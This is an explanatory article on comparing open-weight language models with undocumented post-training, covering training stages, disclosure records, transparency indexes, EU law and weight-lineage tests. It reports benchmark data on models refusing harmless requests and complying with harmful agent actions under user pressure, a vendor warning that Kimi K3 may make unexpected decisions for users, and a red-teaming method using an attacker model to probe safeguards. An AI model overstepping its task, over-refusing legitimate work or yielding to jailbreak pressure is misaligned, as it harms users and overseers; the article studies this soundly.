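# Comparing open-weight models whose post-training and alignment methods are undocumented

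## What an open-weight release contains and what it leaves out

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Most widely used open-weight language models are assistants. Their developers first trained them on a very large body of text, then trained them further to answer questions, use tools and refuse some requests. Developers publish the resulting parameters but usually say far less about how they did the further training. People comparing two such models can therefore often find out how each behaves but not why they differ.

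The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares the company's own model, Beam, with several others. They include Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from its competitor DeepSeek. When users asked for help with fraud, Kimi K3 refused or steered towards something harmless 81.1% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 51.1% of the time. For biological weapons, the figures were 63.0% and 24.4%. On a large sample of ordinary prompts, the two refused almost equally often, 2.4% and 2.0% of the time, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain the gap. Nobody outside the two companies can say which step of training is responsible. DeepSeek may have used fewer examples of refusal, or it may have used many and then weakened their effect at a later stage. Knowing the developer isn't enough to predict the scores either, since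 DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached 77.7% on fraud.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from web pages, books, papers and code. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens for its V4 models. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers already make some choices that affect safety at this stage. For instance, Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's corpus.

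Mid-training continues the prediction task of pretraining on a smaller and richer mix, heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, and strengthens the skills that later stages build on. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe deliberately including instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token mid-training mix for the Allen Institute for AI's models. DeepSeek added agentic data at this stage. Developers generally release a base model after mid-training, so it is a less clean baseline for measuring the effects of post-training than its name suggests.

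Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to example prompts. From these it learns the form of a conversation, a tone and a first set of refusals. The examples that teach refusals can be a small part of the data. In the SFT set for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 "Think" model, about 86,000 of the 2.25 million prompts (just under 4%) came from safety collections.

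Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on those judgements. A common form, which Google used for its Gemma models, assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the checkpoint (the exact set of saved weights) from which training started. Either method can change style, helpfulness and readiness to refuse, though not necessarily all three. In the 32B Olmo 3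 Think model, DPO raised a chat-quality score from 69.1 to 78.6 but the safety score only from 64.8 to 65.3.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses tasks that a program can mark, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. This mainly improves reasoning, coding and exact instruction-following. Developers have since extended the method to tasks that a program can't mark. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot had an earlier model rank its own answers against written rubrics, some of which state the assistant's core values. In V4, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with a version of the model that grades answers by rubric. A stage labelled "reinforcement learning" may therefore include a good deal of alignment training, the part of post-training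 meant to shape values, refusals and conduct.

Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another model, the teacher, and passes on behaviour without passing on weights. In its simplest form the teacher writes the SFT answers; Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to answer their safety prompts, so part of Olmo's manner of refusing comes from another company's model. The newer form, on-policy distillation, has the student write its own answers and pulls its predictions, token by token, towards those of the teachers. DeepSeek gives the quantity to minimise as

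L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ stands for the student's probabilities for the next token and π_Eᵢ for those of teacher i. D_KL measures how much the two differ, and wᵢ is the weight the developer assigns to that teacher. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers to make each V4 model. If one of them specialised in refusals, its weight would be very important for explaining the fraud scores. DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't list the teachers or their weights.

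Few developers run all these stages in this order. DeepSeek fine-tuned its specialists, applied reinforcement learning to each and then distilled them into one model, with no separate round of DPO. The order matters because a later stage can undo part of an earlier one. Reflection trained one teacher for skills and another for safety, then merged the two by distillation. In the safety teacher, reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the SFT model and cut compliance with harmless requests by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. Someone who tests the finished Beam finds 88.9% refusal and 81.5% compliance, but could not work out from those two numbers how each stage changed the model.

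### What is in the download

A typical release consists of a few files and some documents.

| Part | What it holds | What it shows about post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters at the end of training | The combined effect of every stage, with no marks between them |
| Configuration | Number and size of layers, often default generation settings | Very little |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens | Special tokens hint at formats used in training |
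| Chat template | Rules for turning a conversation into one string of text | Reasoning modes, tool format, sometimes a default system prompt |
| Model card | Intended uses, benchmark scores, licence | Often the names of methods, seldom the data |
| Technical report (sometimes) | The developer's own account | Anything from a full recipe to a sentence |

The chat template deserves more attention than it gets, because the same weights can behave differently under different templates. DeepSeek's V4 models have three reasoning modes, each with its own response format, and the most thorough mode also adds a special instruction to the start of the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation). Two testers with identical weight files are therefore testing different behaviour if they choose different modes.

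In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reserve the term "open source" for models released with open code, sufficiently documented training data and a permissive licence. The eight model families they studied, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, come with weights and the code to run them, but not training code or documented training data. Developers disclose even less about post-training. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents for Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen and found that none of the three developers had published the preference data used to train its models.

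Developers usually keep reward models and automated judges private too, although these determine what counts as a good answer during training. They also usually withhold the refusal policy, their written rules on what the model should decline, and it can't be recovered from the weights alone. Reflection's procedure shows why. To make SFT examples, Reflection gave a model the safety policy along with each request, kept the answers that a judge approved, and had another model rewrite the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. It then removed the policy from the prompts before training. Beam therefore learned behavior based on the policy from examples that didn't include its text.

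Intermediate checkpoints would help most, because outsiders could use them to test a model before and after a given training stage. Moonshot released both the base model of Kimi K2 and the finished assistant. These form a matched pair, meaning two checkpoints that differ by a known training step, but here that step is all of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues noted that Qwen 3 32B had no released base model.

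### Three degrees of documentation

A recipe here means the full specification of a model's post-training: its stages, data, objectives, order, teachers and settings. Some developers publish the whole recipe, so that an outsider with enough computing power could run it again. The Allen Institute did so for Olmo 3, releasing data, code and checkpoints for every stage. The developers of Instella-MoE, a model built on AMD hardware, did the same and also released their evaluation protocols, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several chains of checkpoints that researchers can download stage by stage, including Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Even for these models, the documentation may cover only part of the history. The Allen Institute built Tülu 3, for example, on a Llama base model whose pretraining data Meta has not released.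 The best-documented models are also mostly not the ones people most want to compare. The chains on that list stop at 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion.

More often the developer describes the recipe in general terms. *Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot's staff wrote seed prompts on risks such as violence and fraud, that an attacking model turned these into attempts to get around the safeguards, and that a judge model marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The passage does not give the number of prompts or their share of the training mix. Beam's documentation is among the most detailed in this group. Reflection discloses that safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety teacher's SFT data, that the safety tasks in reinforcement learning had a fixed weight of 5%, and that these tasks contained one harmless request for every five harmful ones. Anyone repeating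 the work would still need the prompts and the judge.

Sometimes the post-training recipe is unknown. Chalkidis left Mistral out of the survey because the company's documents do not meaningfully discuss alignment. For Mixtral Instruct, the only description is a sentence naming DPO and "a paired feedback dataset".

These degrees apply to the parts of a recipe as well as to the whole. *DeepSeek-V4* describes number formats and teacher scheduling in fine detail, but its description of the post-training pipeline doesn't mention refusal or safety data. Judging by that description, the model's alignment training counts as unknown. Documentation also doesn't reliably improve over time. Meta reported about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 and described how annotators made them, but the Llama 4 model card refers only to a combination of human and synthetic data.

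### Behaviour and cause

Anyone with the weights and a test can measure how two models differ in behaviour, but working out what caused the difference usually takes documentation or a controlled comparison.

Even the behavioural answer holds only for the test that produced it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares the same two models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 194 malicious requests to agents (models working with tools). Kimi K3 refused 69.6% outright and DeepSeek V4 Flash 58.8%, a gap of about 11 points, compared with 30 in Reflection's fraud conversations. Results also vary sharply between Reflection's own agent tests. At a fixed decision point in a task, Kimi K3 went along with the harmful action in 0.0% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 0.6%. When a simulated user kept pressing for up to 15 turns, the figures were 7.0% and 52.7%. A model can also refuse more requests and still give a larger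 share of unsafe answers. In a Chinese-language benchmark, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 refused 31.72% of requests and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 11.90%, yet 28.43% of Kimi-K2.5's answers were unsafe, against 23.63% of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

Differences in models' behaviour do not by themselves show that their post-training differed. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones (r = −0.032). Refusal of harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, a much wider spread than for harmful compliance. The audit takes this pattern to suggest that post-training pipelines differ more in how broadly they suppress harmless requests than in how reliably they block harmful ones. But the models also differ in other ways, including size, which can have a large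 effect on its own. When Reflection enlarged its safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe the same, refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7%. A reader who saw only the scores might well have attributed the drop to a change in refusal training.

Olmo 3 allows a better-founded causal claim. After SFT and DPO, the 32B Think model scored 68.8 on safety at the end of its first round of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues then continued the same run on the same dataset, from 750 steps to 2,300, and the score rose to 83.6. They can attribute the 14.8-point gain to longer training, at least in this one run, but not to any particular task in the data. Qwen 3 32B scored 69.0 on the same test, about the same as Olmo after the shorter run. Without Qwen's base model or any intermediate checkpoints, an outsider cannot tell whether it reached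 that score at the first stage of post-training or the last.

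## Recording which model was tested and what its developer disclosed

Before testing a model, an evaluator should record exactly which model it is, how it is running, and what its developer has disclosed about post-training. The first two let someone else repeat the test, and the disclosures limit how far anyone can explain the result. The identity part of the record for Moonshot's Kimi K3 looks like this.

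| Field | Entry for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Repository, commit and file hashes of the copy under test |
| Chat template | The file from the same commit, with earlier reasoning passed back in full |
| System prompt | Full text, or "none" |
| Thinking mode | Always on; effort low, high or max (default max) |
| Quantization | MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations, as released |
| Host | Company or own hardware, inference software, any filter on requests or answers |
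| Sampling | In Moonshot's tests: temperature 1.0; top-p 0.95 for single-step tasks, 1.0 for agents |
| Dates | Day of the test, and of each document consulted |

The entries on thinking, quantization and sampling come from the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Temperature and top-p control how random the choice of each token is. The other entries depend on the evaluator's copy of the model and the machine it runs on.

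### How the set-up changes behaviour

The weights need an exact identifier because developers reuse names. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training compute. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's internal test of long coding tasks, against 55.95% for K3. A results table that lists only a "K3-series model" could mean either. Moonshot also offers K3.1 Pro Highspeed, which runs two to three times as fast. It should have its own entry, because developers can speed up a model by changing its weights as well as by using better hardware. Different companies also use similar names. The K2-V2 in *K2-Horizon* comes from the Institute of Foundation Models and is not a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.

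A commit identifies the state of every file in a repository at one moment, so it covers the template and configuration along with the weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents that lets two people confirm they have the same copy, even if they got it from different places. Someone who tests through a hosted service can't calculate a hash, so the best substitute is the exact model name that the service reports, with the date.

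K3's model card gives an example of why the conversation format matters. A user asks for three random numbers. K3 lists five in its reasoning and gives the user the first three. The user then asks for the other two. K3 can answer correctly only if the software has passed back its earlier reasoning along with the visible answer, and many chat templates drop that reasoning to save space. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), warns that K3's output "may become highly unstable" if a harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) leaves the reasoning out, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a session with another model. In a multi-turn safety test, testers could easily mistake the resulting errors for a weakness in K3's training.

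Moonshot also warns in the launch post that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to state them in the system prompt. A test of whether K3 oversteps its task could therefore give different results with and without such a prompt. If the system prompt is recorded as "none", that should mean the tester has checked that the model received no system prompt, because some templates and hosts insert a default when the user supplies none.

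Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds the numbers. At 16 bits per parameter, K3 would take up about 5.56 terabytes, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a guide on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). At four bits, it needs roughly a quarter of that. Moonshot trained K3 to work with the rounded numbers from SFT onward, so the four-bit version is the one it meant people to run. For many other models, the developer releases 16-bit weights and other people make smaller copies, whose refusals may differ from the original's.

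The host matters because it can put a filter in front of the model, and a tester may mistake a request blocked by the filter for a refusal by the model itself. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 in two set-ups. One used Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. The other used the official weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. Running both is a good way to find out whether conditions matter, but it can't isolate the filter's effect because the host, reasoning and filter all change together. Anyone repeating the audit would also need to know how Agarwal turned reasoning off, since, according to the model card, K3 always has it on.

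A host can even answer a request with a different model. When Moonshot compared models on its own coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 had "fallbacks", in which another model takes over a request, on 13 of 80 tasks. The share was 35% on a test of very long software tasks, and Moonshot notes that these fallbacks may have lowered Fable's score.

Some test conditions have little effect on scores. K3 scored 67.5 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with another. On a web-research test, it scored 91.2 when the harness compressed long histories and 90.4 when it didn't. But these tests measure skill, and a change that barely affects coding could still affect refusals.

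### Two models called Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. That score, the second highest on the leaderboard, belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released for download. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but readers could easily have missed this. The experimental model's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis, while the downloadable model's were plainer. When LMArena added the downloadable version a few days later, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the first entry was a customised model.

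The drop of 30 places roughly measures how far tuning for conversation can raise a model's rank with voters. Meta did not document the tuning, so the drop can't show which part of it they liked. Anyone who chose Maverick because of the leaderboard had downloaded a different model from the one ranked there. Recording the commit would have exposed this at once, since no public commit matched the model on LMArena.

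### What developers disclose about post-training

The disclosure part of the record is harder to fill in. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. These figures overstate the quality of the documentation, because the survey detected safety content by keyword. The most common topics were information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256), and a card can mention either without explaining how the developer trained the model to handle it. Often the safety section is just a general warning that the model may produce harmful content.

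The amount of safety documentation depended much more on the developer than on how many people used the model. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety and governance keywords. Documentation from Meta and Google contained many of these keywords, while Qwen's contained few.

Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers rarely disclose in any standard form whether another model wrote the training examples or judged the answers, so users can't tell whether a model's way of refusing requests came from its own developer or from another developer's model. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that lists which models influenced the model, where its alignment came from and how it behaved in safety tests. Few developers publish anything like it yet, so evaluators have to assemble this information themselves.

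The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed checklist for recording what a developer disclosed. Its 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, eight of which directly concern post-training.

| Indicator | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Model stages | Every stage in the model's development |
| Model objectives | What each stage trains for, or how it changes the model |
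| Model dependencies | The models this one derives from, including a teacher used for distillation |
| Synthetic data sources | The five largest sources of machine-generated data |
| Capabilities taxonomy | The skills that post-training aimed to improve |
| Mitigations taxonomy | The steps taken in post-training to reduce risks |
| Mitigations efficacy | The measured effect of those steps |
| Change log | What changed between versions |

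The split between capabilities and mitigations is especially useful here because it separates training for skills from training for safety. A developer can fully meet the capabilities indicator while disclosing nothing about mitigations. "Mitigations efficacy" is the most demanding indicator because it requires a developer to evaluate what its mitigations achieved and publish the result, which gives outsiders something close to a before-and-after comparison.

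Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the 2025 index, which revised the indicators and raised the requirements for several of them. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Meta's score fell 29 points to the low thirties, inferred from the three companies' average of 30. All three publish weights, which helps on some indicators, but they still scored below the overall average.

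These totals cover topics from water use to whistleblower protection, so a company can gain or lose many points without changing what it discloses about post-training. One group of four indicators is more relevant, covering basic facts about the model, its architecture, its dependencies and the computing power needed to run it. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in this group, so none of them adequately disclosed the models that theirs derived from. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored some points, but they could have done so without naming their teacher models, because publishing a model's weights also reveals its size and architecture.

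For this record, the answers to the eight questions matter more than the total score. Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes the transparency reports behind the scores. IBM and Meta wrote their own reports, while the index's staff compiled those for Alibaba and DeepSeek from public material. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so some of IBM's lead over the two Chinese developers may reflect the effort it put into answering. The scores apply to IBM's Granite 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4, so DeepSeek's score doesn't show what the company discloses about V4. The index did not score Moonshot.

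### Scoring openness model by model

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scores the openness of individual models instead of companies. Its index gives 0 to 3 points for each of several components. *Openness Index Specification V1.0*, a draft from 2025, gives examples of each level. For post-training data, DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 0, meaning no disclosure or only general references. Llama 3.3 70B got 1 for partly describing the sources. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 got 2 because Nvidia described all its sources and released a significant part of the data. Olmo 3 got 3 for full release of the data.

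On the separate scale for method, Qwen3 got 1 for describing its architecture, DeepSeek V3.2 got 2 for a general account of its training, and Olmo 3 got 3 for full technical detail. A model can score well on this scale even if its developer says nothing about refusals, because describing the optimisers, settings and reinforcement learning algorithms is enough.

Under its *Openness Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis averages the points for pretraining and post-training data, adds those for weights, licence, method and code, and converts the sum from a maximum of 18 to a scale of 100. Because of the averaging, fully releasing previously undisclosed post-training data adds only 1.5 points out of 18, or about 8 on the final scale. A permissive licence for the data can add another 1.5 points. A developer that disclosed nothing about its data could still score 67 out of 100 with open weights,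 a free licence and fully published methods and code.

The fully documented Olmo 3.1 32B Think scored 89 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* in early December 2026. Several other models had the same score, including the Swiss model Apertus 70B, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed with 83. No model from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba was in the top fifteen. DeepSeek V3.2's score can be roughly estimated from the draft specification. It would get six points for open weights under the permissive MIT licence, two for its account of method and none for data, for a total of 8 out of 18, or 44, if it gets no credit for training code.

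Two of the index's rules are worth copying into any record. First, when a developer builds on another company's base model, the base model's licence and missing documentation can lower the new model's score. This affects models such as Composer 2, which Cursor built on a Kimi model. The evaluator should fill in separate disclosure records for the base model and the later training, because a thorough account of the later training doesn't fill gaps in the base model's documentation. Second, when a developer updates a model, only disclosures explicitly about the new release count, unless the developer declares which parts have stayed the same. In the draft, GLM-4.5 scored 3 for method and its successor GLM-4.6 scored 1.

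Researchers at Radboud University run the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 points. It rates the data behind the base model separately from the data behind the "end user model", meaning the assistant after post-training, so readers can easily spot a developer that documents pretraining well but keeps its instruction and preference data private. But the index puts all post-training data under one heading, so a developer could rate "partly open" by publishing mathematics problems while withholding every safety example. The index covers training methods under its entries for training code, code documentation and published papers.

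### The disclosure record for Kimi K3

Moonshot published a 47-page technical report on K3 with the weights in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) says that post-training centred on reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot's overview of the report, carried in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, adds that the company synthesised tasks on a large scale for general reasoning, general agents and coding agents. According to Diogenes's independent notes on the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot started with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, and then distilled all nine into one. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that there was one specialist for each of the three domains at each of three effort levels, and Moonshot built them all itself.

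Together with the model card and the launch post, these documents produce the following record.

| Item | Skills training | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | SFT, reinforcement learning, distillation | Unknown |
| Data | Synthesised tasks for reasoning, agents and coding | Unknown |
| Teachers | Nine in-house specialists, by domain and effort | No safety specialist listed; safety tasks within the nine unknown |
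| Rules on what to refuse | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Measured results | 45 benchmarks in the model card | None in the model card |
| Admitted side effects | Too ready to act on ambiguous instructions | Unknown |

The alignment column is based only on those documents, so a paragraph in the body of the technical report could change it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, by contrast, has a safety chapter with one section on training and separate sections on evaluation. Diogenes' notes cover an evaluation of K3's hacking ability. This belongs in the record as a measurement of a risk, but it does not show what Moonshot did to reduce that risk.

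In the teachers row, "in-house" describes the nine specialists but doesn't specify who wrote the earlier SFT answers. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weaker results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation from other companies' models, but this is a guess from test scores and doesn't belong in a record of disclosures.

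Moonshot's earlier work is not enough to fill the gaps. *Kimi K2* described safety prompts and rubrics that included the assistant's values, and Moonshot may well have used something similar again. But the newer model came a year later and is much larger, and none of the documents above states that Moonshot reused this part of the method. The K2 method can go into the record as a note, labelled as such.

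Entries need dates because disclosures change quickly. An article from the launch, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, listed K3's active parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Within two weeks, Moonshot had published the active parameter count and much of the training methods.

### Why a gap counts as "unknown"

Evaluators should record alignment training as "unknown" when the developer doesn't mention it, and as "absent" only when the developer states that it did none. Mistral came close to stating this in 2023, when it wrote in the model card for Mistral 7B Instruct that the model had no moderation mechanisms.

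K3's high refusal rate doesn't justify writing "present", just as the missing paragraph doesn't justify writing "absent". *K2-Horizon* reports that K3 refused 96.0% of requests on UAE Safety, a benchmark for the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused the same percentage, although DeepSeek's description of its post-training doesn't mention refusal data either. Something in each model's training taught it to refuse, but not necessarily a dedicated safety stage. The models may have learned to refuse from SFT answers written by another assistant, or from chatbot conversations in their pretraining text.

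Treating undocumented alignment training as absent would also spoil comparisons. Suppose an evaluator labels twenty models as having alignment training or not, then checks whether the training goes with safer behaviour. If K3 goes into the "no training" group, its high refusal rate will count as evidence that such training makes little difference. The analysis would actually compare developers who write about safety with developers who don't. Excluding models whose training is unknown avoids this error, but it shrinks the sample and may make it unrepresentative, since developers who document their safety work may also do more of it.

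The same rule applies to numbers. Moonshot's own coding benchmark includes some cybersecurity and safety-related tasks, and the company reports how many tasks competing models refused or handed over: 14 of 80 for Claude Fable 5, 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 for GPT-5.5. It gives no figure for K3, so the record should list that number as unknown, even though zero is a plausible guess.

### What EU law requires, and who sees it

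Developers must document some of this for regulators. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

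The documentation must cover training methods and techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is meant to optimise, and where the data came from. For models with "systemic risk", it must also describe any adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Complete documentation would supply most of the information missing from K3's record.

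The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act, includes a form that specifies who may receive each item. Developers provide the description of the training process to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but not to outside evaluators. Companies that build products on a model receive less information, covering its capabilities, limits and data. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing more but doesn't require it, and Meta declined to sign.

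The public gets a summary of the training content. The Commission's template for this summary covers data from every stage, including alignment, and has a section for naming the models that generated synthetic data. The summary is the most useful legal document for this kind of record because it might name a teacher model that the technical report leaves out. It doesn't cover objectives, the order of stages or the rules on refusals.

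Open-source releases are exempt from the technical documentation and the package for downstream companies, but they still need the public summary and a copyright policy. To qualify, the provider has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so providers of the largest open models have to give regulators full documentation, while providers of smaller ones may not have to give them any on how the models were trained. Someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then has to document only the modification.

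Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's training compute exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token. With 104.2 billion active parameters, K3 would pass the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 used 15.5 trillion, and 华尔街见闻 notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the figure for K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on a little over 32 trillion tokens, which puts it just under the threshold at about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, before counting any post-training. If K3 stayed below the threshold, the exemption would depend on the Kimi K3 License, which Diogenes describes as more restrictive than the licences on the rest of the release.

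## Testing whether two models share weights

Developers sometimes don't disclose which model they started from, but outsiders can often check. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a descendant keeps most of its parent's structure and some of its behaviour. Models trained from separate random starting values don't share that structure, even if they were trained on the same text. Tests of lineage, or descent by weights, measure how similar two models are and compare that with the similarity between unrelated models.

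Which tests are possible depends on what the tester can get hold of.

| Access to the suspected descendant | What else the tester needs | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Its answers to prompts | The suspected parent and a set of unrelated models | Unusually similar behaviour, probably from shared ancestry |
| The probabilities it gives to chosen texts | The parent's training data in order or, for a family tree, data from the fine-tuning tasks | Descent from a particular training run, or a likely parent for each model |
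| Its weights | The other model's weights | Shared ancestry of whole models or of single parts |
| Training logs and checkpoints | The developer's cooperation | How the developer trained the model |

### Comparing answers to random prompts

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for hosted models that return only their answers. The tester sends the same short random prompts to the suspected parent and the suspected descendant and counts how often both continue with the same token. Each model gives its most likely token, so random sampling doesn't affect the comparison. The tester avoids prompts such as "To be or not to" because almost any model would continue them the same way.

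A high rate of agreement proves little by itself. In one of the benchmarks that Nikolić and colleagues built, the most similar pair of pretrained models agreed on 64% of random prompts. The tester therefore needs unrelated models as controls, to show how much similarity arises without shared ancestry. The controls should resemble the suspected parent in purpose and ability. For a French coding model, good controls would be other models that handle French, code or both. The tester measures how often each model agrees with the suspected descendant, and reports a relationship only if the suspected parent's rate is significantly higher than every control's.

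Suppose an evaluator uses 1,000 prompts, and the suspected descendant agrees with the suspected parent on 61% of them and with the closest control on 44%. The standard test for two proportions divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (0.61 − 0.44) / √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 1000) ≈ 0.17 / 0.0223 ≈ 7.6

The value 0.525 is the average of the two rates. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 70 trillion tries. The formula doesn't account for both rates coming from the same prompts, but with a gap this wide, that makes no practical difference. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every control and tightens the thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If any p-value exceeds its threshold, the evaluator doesn't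 report a relationship.

Chance is therefore not the main worry in this example. The conclusion would be much weaker if both suspects were coding models and all the controls were general-purpose ones, because any two coding models might agree on 61% of prompts. Similar training data or distillation from the suspected parent could also produce that much agreement. The opposite error is possible if one of the controls is an undisclosed descendant of the suspected parent, which will raise the baseline and hide a real relationship. Even a sound positive result doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third.

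Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. When they used 3,000 prompts per model to search among many possible parents, precision (the share of reported relationships that were real) was 90 to 95%, and recall (the share of real relationships that were found) was 80 to 90%. Precision was close to 100% when the tester named a single suspected parent in advance.

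On the benchmark of models with under a billion parameters, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample makes smaller similarities statistically significant, including those unrelated to ancestry. The choice of controls mattered far more. With only four controls picked at random, precision was 55% on the benchmark of larger, general-purpose models and below 10% on the more varied small ones, so it makes sense to check the list of controls before the p-value when reading a claim of this kind.

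The tester can also use fewer prompts by choosing those on which the candidate parents and controls tend to disagree. Nikolić and colleagues reached about the same accuracy with 500 chosen prompts as with 3,000 random ones, but the formal guarantee on false positives no longer holds when prompts are chosen this way. These results all come from models much smaller than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and long post-training could remove more of the parent's behaviour than the fine-tuning in these benchmarks did.

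Similar behaviour can be misleading evidence that two models share weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 7B with those of eight other models, four of them fine-tunes of Llama 2. The closest match was the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately, so using this measure to find Llama 2's nearest relative would have picked the wrong model.

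### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also found that unrelated models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. Their test avoids this problem by looking for a trace of one particular training run, since language models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the order is random, and what an unrelated model remembers would match that order only by chance.

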